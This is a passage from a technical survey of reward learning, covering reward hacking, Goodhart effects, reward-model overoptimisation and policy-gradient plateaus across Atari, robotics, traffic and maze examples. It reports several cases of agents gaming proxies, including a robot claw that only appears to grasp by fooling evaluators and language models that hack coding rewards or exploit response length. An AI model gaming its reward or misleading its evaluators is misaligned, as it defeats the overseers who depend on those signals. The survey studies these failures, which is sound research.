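A goal that ends the run, as in the nine-cell maze, is an extreme case of the first feature, because the agent can reach it only once. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient may first resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the fitted reward gives the therapist credit for each short success, the therapist may keep repeating the first exercise, since a cured patient leaves and the reward stops. Potential-based shaping would remove this incentive.

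The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The evidence for larger environments therefore consists of examples, mainly from Atari games.

### The ladder and the window

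Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. In most experiments, a program compared clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, by the points scored in them. It compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips per run, spread throughout training. In a separate test, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

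New agents trained on the finished reward model did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a finished model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues published videos of these agents, and Marklund and colleagues describe two of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, but it stays on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent has to jump to a window to catch a suspect, but it keeps walking left and right underneath it.

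The theory explains the ladder example well. The top rung is useful only because it leads to the key, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues add that completing the level ends the game, but Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from their agents, so that play looked like one continuous episode. The argument requires only that the goal be much harder to revisit than the rung.

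Walking under the window also fits the theory. However, the agent sometimes jumps and misses the suspect, which suggests that the reward model also gives reward for almost catching him. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a separate fault. A near miss is not a step towards a catch, so conflation of means and ends doesn't explain that reward.

The frozen reward models appear to have been trained on the program's comparisons, which counted only the points inside each clip, so human expectations don't explain why these models gave reward early. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. With the program's comparisons, the fitted reward generally matched the score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, so an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. If a reward model gives reward just before the agent takes the key, an agent that stops there can keep collecting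 it, which is the same effect that conflation has.

Comparisons also provide little information about the size of a reward. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. A reward model can therefore underestimate a large reward, which makes stopping short of it more attractive. In the three-state example, a proxy reward of 10 instead of 20 for the terminal goal would halve the threshold for staying, from 0.39 to about 0.20.

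Human judges did cause traps in other runs. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors, who preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. Their preferences created "reward pits" in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked the agent down for dying, which the game score does not do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. These cases are closer to what Marklund and colleagues have in mind, since the contractors were rewarding what they took to be good means to the goal. But each game had only one run with human judges to examine, and the contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs, which accounts for part of the poor result in Montezuma's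 Revenge.

Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Ibarz and colleagues likewise found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When the comparisons continued, the judge could give a new exploit a low rating soon after the agent began to use it.

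### A claw in front of the camera

Continued comparisons help only if the evaluators can recognise the trick. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Dharna and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw the scene from only one angle.

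This reward model fit its data accurately, because people did prefer the clips with the misplaced claw. More comparisons of the same kind would have strengthened the preference. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI doesn't give figures for how often the robot misplaced its claw or how well it grasped after the change.

The claw is often grouped with reward misgeneralisation, but its error arose at a different stage. In reward misgeneralisation, the reward model can learn from correct answers and still extend them wrongly to behaviour that nobody has judged.

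### Right about the clips, wrong about the agent

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a learned reward can misgeneralise badly even with plenty of correct data. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons generated from the true reward, then trained one set of agents on the fitted reward and another on the true reward.

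| Task | Fitted reward's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on fitted reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the person's mouth but sometimes continued past it to behind the head. In nearly all the clips, the spoon approached from the front, where a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth also meant a smaller distance. The learned reward favored a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

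Tien and colleagues checked whether poor training could explain the results. In Reacher, the fitted reward gave the spinning policy a return of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward 3.4. The agent had learned the behaviour that scored higher under the fitted reward, so poor training was not the cause.

The high accuracy is misleading because the test clips, like the training clips, came from a competent policy with various amounts of random noise added. The fitted reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in those clips. But it also rewarded high speed in one of the joints, and the trained agent spun its arm at very high speeds that the clips had not trained the reward model to penalise. The true reward in Reacher does not depend on joint angles or speeds, and when Tien and colleagues removed them from the reward model's input, the agent performed much better.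 Accuracy on unseen comparisons was a poor guide to policy quality throughout, and some reward models with more than 99 per cent accuracy still produced bad policies.

The spinning arm has a cause other than conflation, since spinning is not a step towards the target. The reward model had learned to reward a feature that happened to fit the comparisons, an error that *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls reward confusion. Language models trained on human preferences are prone to a similar error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how models can keep exploiting response length unless developers separate it from content quality.

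In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how little each comparison reveals. If a person always prefers a robot that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box, the answers fit a preference for large boxes and a preference for red boxes equally well. More comparisons of the same two boxes can't show which preference the person has.

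They tested this in four simulated tasks, each with a red and a blue cube of different sizes, in which the robot had to handle the larger cube. In each task, the larger cube kept the same colour throughout training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. Their method adds a short reason to each comparison, such as that the robot picked up the large box, and trains the reward model to account for the choice using the features that match the reason. Across their experiments, this made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives under changed conditions, and policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks. However, the comparisons in the cube tasks were synthetic, and the reasons real people give may be vaguer or wrong.

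Hwang and colleagues connect such failures with the causal form of Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. In the training clips, redness correlated with what the person wanted, but making a robot choose red boxes doesn't make it choose large ones. The ladder is a different case, because climbing it does help the agent get the key. The reward model rewarded the agent for this useful step, but also for staying on the ladder.

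## Does more optimisation remove a trap or make the outcome worse?

Whether longer training or a larger neural network stops an agent from circling depends on why it circles. In the nine-cell maze with no bonus, training tends to lead a shuttling agent out of the trap, because going on to the goal even occasionally raises its return. With a bonus of 0.5 for entering cell A, shuttling has a return of 2.63, and walking on from A in one visit out of a hundred lowers it to 2.56, so training keeps the agent in the trap.

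Nobody can do this calculation for a large environment, so researchers have studied more generally which proxies are safe to optimise and how often optimisation makes the outcome worse.

### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy with poor results on the true reward. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

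J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is a policy's expected return.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores more than another while being worth less. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth twice as much. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. Giving 1 point for every room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the last is worth 3, because cleaning the first two rooms then scores more than cleaning the last one but is worth less.

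The robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Most learning agents choose their actions with some randomness, at least during training, so they have infinitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One gives every policy the same score. The other ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward; an example is the true reward with potential-based shaping added.

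The proof relies on a simple fact about returns. A policy's *occupancy measure* η(s, a) is how often, with discounting, the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return is

J = Σ R(s, a) η(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. It is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, which means that each extra visit adds the same amount however many there are already.

Suppose a boat spends each minute racing, circling a lagoon or drifting, and then faces the same choice again. Its occupancy measure is the share of time it spends on each activity, up to a constant factor. The true objective counts 1 for each minute of racing, while the game's score counts 4 for a minute of racing, 3 for circling and 0 for drifting. If the boat replaces one minute of racing and one of drifting with two of circling, it loses 4 points and gains 6, so its score rises by 2, but its true return falls by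 1.

Because returns are linear, this trade has the same effect under every policy that mixes racing and drifting. Even a boat that races 98 per cent of the time and drifts for the rest can raise its score this way. So it doesn't help to consider only policies that are close to the best one under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues show that their theorem covers both cases.

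Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy does exist for any true reward and any finite set of policies. For example, if the boat has to pick one activity and stick to it, racing scores 4, circling 3 and drifting 0, against true values of 1, 0 and 0. The score puts no pair in the wrong order, so it is unhackable on these three policies. The proof gradually changes the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. The two policies then tie, and the reward that produces the tie is unhackable, although it no longer gives the original ranking.

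*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement of this theorem by adding the requirement that the occupancy measures don't all lie on one straight line. If they do, every pair of policies ties at the same moment and the proxy becomes constant. The occupancy measures of two policies always lie on one line, so the theorem excludes sets of that size. The correction is otherwise minor, because the occupancy measures of larger sets rarely do.

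The same work proves the result about stochastic policies without using linearity. If some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the two returns rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no policy has such a change, the two returns rank all policies alike. This argument also applies to an agent that has the right reward but plans with an inaccurate model of its environment.

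A hackable proxy may still do no harm. The boat's highest possible score comes from racing all the time, so an agent that finds the highest-scoring policy does what its designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would almost never produce them.

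*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. It adapts an economic model in which workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues instead that an incomplete score can still rank behaviour correctly for a particular task. It attributes the danger to combining an incomplete score with an optimiser that turns a rare error into a common one. The boat example supports this more cautious view, since its score wrongly rewards circling but not enough to make circling the best policy.

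### Where training changes direction

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why optimising a proxy can help at first and do harm later. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Because a policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure, each reward function corresponds to a direction in this solid, and a corner that lies farthest in that direction is a best policy for that reward. The angle between two rewards' directions measures how much they disagree, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies alike. Potential-based shaping doesn't change a reward's direction.

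For the boat, the solid is a triangle with corners for racing, circling and drifting. If x is the share of time spent racing and y is the share spent circling, the share spent drifting is 1 − x − y. Training starts from a random policy at (1/3, 1/3). In this example, racing now earns only 2 points a minute, while circling still earns 3 and drifting 0.

The average of the three is 5/3 points. The score rises fastest if each activity's share changes in proportion to its points minus this average. The differences are +1/3 for racing, +4/3 for circling and −5/3 for drifting. At first the boat races more, because both racing and circling replace drifting. The path reaches the edge of the triangle at (0.4, 0.6), where there is no drifting left to replace. The score can then rise only if circling replaces racing, so training turns along the edge and ends at (0, 1). The true return per minute, which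 equals x, rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and then falls to 0.

This is a Goodhart effect, and whether it occurs depends on how many points racing earns:

| Points for racing | Angle between score and true reward | Racing at the start | Racing when drifting stops | Racing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101° | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 79° | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 46° | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1 |

If racing earns 1 point, the true return falls from the start. The boat ends up circling all the time, just as it does with 2 points, but there is no Goodhart effect. The effect occurs only when racing earns between 1.5 and 3 points, which corresponds to angles between 90 and 60 degrees. Above 3 points, more optimisation improves the true return throughout.

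In a larger environment the path can meet many faces of the solid and turn at each one. The true return may start to fall at any of these turns, or it may keep rising after all of them. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, and they show that this makes a harmful turn more likely as optimisation continues. They expect most training methods to roughly follow this path. That is plausible for small environments, but a neural network that learns from its own limited experience may take a rather different route.

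### How often does the true return fall?

To estimate how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues generated a large number of small environments. Some were grids with sides of up to 14 cells, with or without a cliff that the agent could fall off. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random connections. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, R₀ and R₁, and set between 10 and 90 per cent of the values to zero. R₀ was the true reward, and ten mixtures of the two served as proxies:

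R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with t between 0 and 1.

They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the best policy, and recorded the true return along the way. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points, the true return ended below its earlier peak. This figure includes even small drops, which were much more common than large ones.

In a further test on randomly connected environments, drops were less severe for short-sighted agents (those with a low discount factor γ), but the relationship was very weak, with a correlation of 0.07. The fitted line rises from a drop of about 0.3 per cent of the possible range of true returns at γ = 0 to about 1 per cent at γ = 1. The size of the drop correlated more strongly with the angle between the proxy and the true reward, at 0.29. The number of states made no significant difference.

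The discount factor has a much larger effect in the loop arithmetic for CoastRunners than in the experiment, and the experiment's design may explain the difference. In the main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues used only rewards that were zero or negative outside the end states. An agent could avoid penalties by staying away from bad states, but it couldn't earn points by going round in circles, which is the most familiar kind of trap.

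The 19.3 per cent figure shows that Goodhart effects don't require an ingenious exploit or a peculiar environment. It isn't the probability that a real proxy will fail, because it is an average over the settings the researchers happened to choose, and designers don't draw rewards at random. A real proxy is more likely to be accurate in the situations its designer thought about and badly wrong in others, whereas these mixtures were usually somewhat wrong everywhere.

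The figure also leaves out proxies that lower the true return from the start, because these don't count as a drop. The experiment doesn't include learning failures either, because the researchers computed the policies with full knowledge of each environment instead of letting agents learn by trial and error.

### Sudden changes in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied agents that learn by trial and error. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy. With five of the proxies, larger networks got a lower true reward. In four of these five, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size, a drop they call a phase transition.

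One of the traffic tasks produced a trap. The agent controls self-driving cars that must merge onto a highway from a ramp, among many other cars that follow a model of human driving. The true objective is mainly to keep commutes short, and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there. Highway traffic then flowed freely, which raised the average speed even though the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived.

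The proxy was the same for every network, so the small ones presumably merged because they couldn't represent or find the higher-scoring policy. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, a larger network adds policies to the set, and one of the new policies may score higher on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. Tests on smaller networks would have given the designer little warning.

Pan and colleagues found similar results when they increased capability in other ways. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in a traffic task while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same. In Riverraid, a game where the player flies a plane along a river, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose and then fell as training on this proxy continued.

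Greater capability sometimes helped. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks usually flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The simulation kept running, so they collected a high proxy reward without advancing.

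*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold in language models. In its coding environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked the reward in 8 per cent of cases at the end of training, while three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so in 45 to 50 per cent. One version with extra training to follow instructions scored highest on a test of how well the models had learned what the evaluator rewards, but it hacked less than other models with such training, so a greater ability to exploit a reward does not always mean a greater tendency to do it.

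### How far can optimisation push a learned reward?

The decline can also be smooth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for language models that learn from a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores, the *gold* rewards, as the true reward and used its comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

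They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moved the model's answers from where they started, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed two formulas:

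best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the initial rise and β the later fall. In best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

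Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as extremely long ones, and the proxy's scores become unreliable there. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, then half of any improvement in the proxy score is real, so the gold reward keeps rising with it.

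Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against for longer before the gold reward fell. The size of the language model mattered less than the traffic experiments might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that their laws may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't improve the curve and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

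The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a reason why fresh human comparisons helped in the Atari experiments. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the total is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from renewing the reward model. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

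Later work has largely confirmed the rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites a result that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-n, optimise only when the model is in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers an explanation for the rise. Picking the best of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ gains about σ√(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log n for large n. The gain is therefore roughly proportional to d, as in the formula.

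Aouad and colleagues also add something that the earlier laws did not describe cleanly, the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of K allow a gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds about log M, the data contain too little information to support further gains. The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold reward rose in line with √log M, although log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Either way, extra data help slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

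These experiments concern single answers, so the model has no cycle of states to settle in. They show how a learned reward can make the outcome worse, but a trap in a game or a maze also requires a set of states that the agent can get stuck in.

### When more training helps

More optimisation can improve the outcome when good behaviour earns the most reward but the agent hasn't learned it yet. *SpecBench* (2026) appears to be an example. It compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the models passed most of the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the best still had one.

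This trend is the opposite of the one in the traffic task, probably because the two proxies reward different things. A program that works properly also passes the visible tests, so a more capable model can earn full marks without cheating. In the traffic task, a car that merges always produces a lower average speed than one that stays on the ramp, so a more capable agent gains by stopping.

An agent's skill can also determine which behaviour earns more reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied language models that could earn reward by solving tasks or by hacking. Some solved tasks for a while and then returned to hacking as training continued. When the researchers made the tasks easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count in each round of training.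 As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner.

In the maze, a bonus of 0.1 for entering cell A may trap an agent only temporarily. With that bonus, shuttling is worth 0.53 and finishing is worth 0.91. If the agent walks on from A in one visit out of a hundred, its return rises from 0.53 to 0.55, so training can lead it on to the goal. A rising proxy return doesn't show that the agent is escaping, since the return also rises when a bonus of 0.5 draws the agent deeper into the trap. Even with the small bonus, the agent has to try walking on often enough to learn that this raises its return.

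## Why do agents get stuck when the reward is right?

In the nine-cell maze with no bonus, the agent earns 1 for entering the goal and nothing for anything else. An agent that never reaches the goal under this reward has learned badly. It may explore without ever finding the reward, follow a misleading guide towards it, settle too early on a second-best policy, or act on its own mistaken estimates.

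### A reward the agent never meets

Many agents learn by a *policy-gradient* method. The agent acts for a while, adds up its reward and adjusts its network to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the total. If the total is zero, the network doesn't change, so an agent that never enters the goal keeps its initial policy however long it trains.

The first success has to come by chance, and the odds fall very quickly as the goal gets farther away. Suppose the goal is ten steps away, a run lasts ten steps, and the agent picks one of four directions at random at each step. If only one route reaches the goal in time, the agent finds it about once in a million runs.

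Researchers have tried to make such rewards easier to learn from. Curiosity methods give the agent extra reward for events it failed to predict. Hindsight experience replay treats the place where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal, so the agent at least learns how to get somewhere. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) tested both in mazes, and neither reliably led the agent to the goal. With hindsight replay, the agent learned about reaching nearby places, but this did not carry over to the real goal.

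### Close to the goal, behind a wall

A designer can instead reward the agent for getting close. Trott and colleagues studied a reward given once, at the end of each run. The agent receives 1 if it has reached the goal and −d otherwise, where d is its distance from the goal. Reaching the goal still earns the highest reward, so getting stuck counts as a learning failure.

Suppose a dead end lies 2 units from the goal, behind a wall, and the way round leads through places 5 units away. An agent that stops in the dead end earns −2. An agent that tries to go round earns 1 if it reaches the goal, which happens with probability p, and −5 if it ends up 5 units away. Its average reward is p − 5(1 − p), which is better than −2 only if p is above one half. An agent early in training rarely succeeds that often, so it learns to stay in the dead end, which is then both a trap and a local optimum.

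Turning the distance into a potential that is zero at the end of the run would remove the dead end's advantage. But it would also add the same amount to the return of every run from a given start, so an agent that compares whole runs would again be unable to tell one failure from another.

The remedy that Trott and colleagues propose, Sibling Rivalry, uses pairs of runs with the same policy, starting point and goal. A run that reaches the goal still earns 1. Any other run earns

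min(0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to where the other run ended)).

If both runs stop in the dead end, each earns −2. If one leaves and ends 5 units from the goal and 4 units from the other run, it earns −1, which is better than if both had stayed. But the run that stayed now earns 0, which would reinforce the dead end. The method therefore leaves the run closer to the goal out of the update unless it reached the goal or the two runs ended within a set distance of each other. Once the agent usually succeeds, a failed run is usually paired with one that reached the goal. The failed run's distances to the goal and to its partner then cancel, so it earns 0. This restores the original reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

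Trott and colleagues tried this on four tasks. In the first, a point moves through a maze. In the second, a simulated robot "ant" has to get around a U-shaped wall. In the third, the agent moves over a 13-by-13 grid, switching pixels on or off to copy a picture. The fourth is a building task in Minecraft.

| Task | Distance reward alone | With paired runs | Goal reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | Never reached the goal | Found the goal in all five experiments | Hindsight replay learned it in one of five |
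| Ant maze | Stuck at the wall | Found the goal in all five experiments | Curiosity found it in two of five; hindsight replay in three, without becoming good at it |
| Pixel grid | No progress | Learned the task | Hindsight replay learned it quickly; curiosity failed |
| Minecraft | Stopped placing blocks | Built most structures accurately | Not compared |

In the longest U-shaped mazes, where nearly every point is farther from the goal than the dead end is, the method worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for leaving out the closer run. It also requires the designer to control how each run starts, which is easy in a simulator but often hard elsewhere.

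The pixel grid is unusual because nothing blocks the agent's path to the target. Every correct switch brings the picture closer to it. But an agent that is still acting mostly at random switches on more wrong pixels than right ones, so it learns that switching lowers its reward and stops. In Minecraft, agents stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 runs, presumably for the same reason.

Penalties can have a similar effect. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, added a penalty for large actions to standard simulated control tasks. In some of them, agents learned to keep the penalty low and neglected the task. Agents did better when they first trained on the task alone and the penalty was added later, especially when it was heavy. Both groups ended up training on the same reward, so the reward cannot explain the difference.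 The benefit came mainly from the network trained in the first stage, and clearing the agent's stored experience between stages changed little.

### Learning reinforces what the agent already does

An agent can also stall when it knows every reward exactly. Take a single choice among three actions. A *softmax* policy gives each action a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. A policy-gradient update then changes the score of action a in proportion to

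π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the action's probability, r(a) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. Suppose the agent already has a strong habit of taking the second-best action:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| Second best | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.0078 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.01 | −0.0089 |

The average reward is 0.892. The best action earns 0.108 more than that and the second-best only 0.008 more, but the agent takes the second-best action 98 times as often, so the second-best action's score rises seven times as fast. The probability of the best action therefore falls at first, from 1 per cent to a little over half a per cent, and recovers only after the worst action has almost disappeared. With a step size of 0.4, the agent needs about 5,000 updates to reach the point where it takes the best action half the time.

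Training is on a *plateau*, where the slope upward is almost flat. The habit is not a local optimum, because moving a little probability to the best action always raises the average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows how much depends on the starting point. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that began with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to the best one after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to leave the second-best action.

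Mei and colleagues also prove that with exact gradients and a small enough step size, softmax policy gradient always eventually reaches the best policy, and that its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. For environments with many states, their proof assumes that training can start in any state, so it doesn't cover a maze in which every run begins at the fork. They give an example in which training never starts in some states and converges to a policy that is not the best.

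Even where the guarantee holds, convergence may take absurdly long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a chain of states with at most three actions each. Training uses exact gradients, starts from every state equally often and begins with all actions equally likely. Even so, the number of updates needed to learn each state along the main chain is at least roughly the number needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Leaving constants aside, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes about 30,000, the state two places after that more than 5 million, and the state another two places along more than 10 billion. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, so it shows that learning can be this slow but provides little evidence about ordinary tasks.

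Plateaus also appear when one network learns several things at once. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses an agent that must learn the right action in each of two situations. If the agent acts correctly with probability J, its learning signal is proportional to J(1 − J). In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer every time, the signal is proportional to 1 − J. At J = 0.01, the agent's signal is 100 times weaker than the supervised one, because the agent learns only from its own rare successes.

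A shared network makes this worse because improvement in one situation can push performance in the other down to where learning is slowest. In one set of simulations, a fifth of the runs crossed an extremely flat plateau. The problem went away when Schaul and colleagues either gave each situation its own network or trained the agent on actions chosen uniformly at random.

### Committing too early

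*Natural policy gradient* divides each update by the action's probability, so rare actions are no longer at a disadvantage. In the three-action example, with exact rewards and the same step size, the best action becomes as likely as the second best after about 115 updates instead of 5,000. Popular methods such as proximal policy optimisation, which Trott and colleagues used in the mazes, were developed from this idea.

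The advantage depends on knowing the reward of every action at every update, but a real agent learns only the reward of the action it has just tried. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave such an agent two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. Learning methods usually subtract a number called the *baseline* from each reward before the update. With a baseline of −1, even the action with reward 0 counts as +1, so whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely. They ran the agent 100 times at each of three step sizes, and it settled on the action with reward 0 in 5 runs at the smallest step size, 14 at the middle one and 22 at the largest.

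Whether the agent can lock itself in for ever depends on how fast the other action dies out. Suppose the agent keeps taking the wrong action, and the probability of the right one falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of never trying the right action is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …,

which shrinks to zero, so sooner or later the agent tries it. If the probability halves each time instead, the chance is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which levels off at about 0.29. More than a quarter of such agents would never try the right action at all.

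In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove a general trade-off between the speed and certainty of convergence. Their *committal rate* measures how quickly the probabilities of other actions shrink when an agent keeps choosing the same one. Plain softmax policy gradient commits slowly enough to avoid getting stuck. Without outside information about which action is best, a method that is certain to converge to it can do so no faster than 1/t, and any faster method has some chance of settling permanently on a wrong action. The proof assumes that the agent observes rewards without noise.

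An agent is less likely to get stuck if its baseline, the amount it subtracts from each reward, is the reward it currently expects. An action that yields less than expected then becomes less likely after each try. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient with this baseline can reach the best policy even from sampled rewards. Chung and colleagues prove that continuing to sample every action with sufficient probability is also enough to reach the best policy.

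A policy that is guaranteed to find the best action eventually can still be far from it after a training run of ordinary length. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for a single repeated choice, plain softmax policy gradient with sampled rewards finds the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size. In its experiments with four actions, all runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 converged quickly. After a million steps, however, one run in ten was still far from the best action with a step size of 100, and three in ten were with a step size of 1,000. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee to policies that compute their scores from features of the actions, and reports similar plateaus and oscillations.

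### Errors that the agent steers towards

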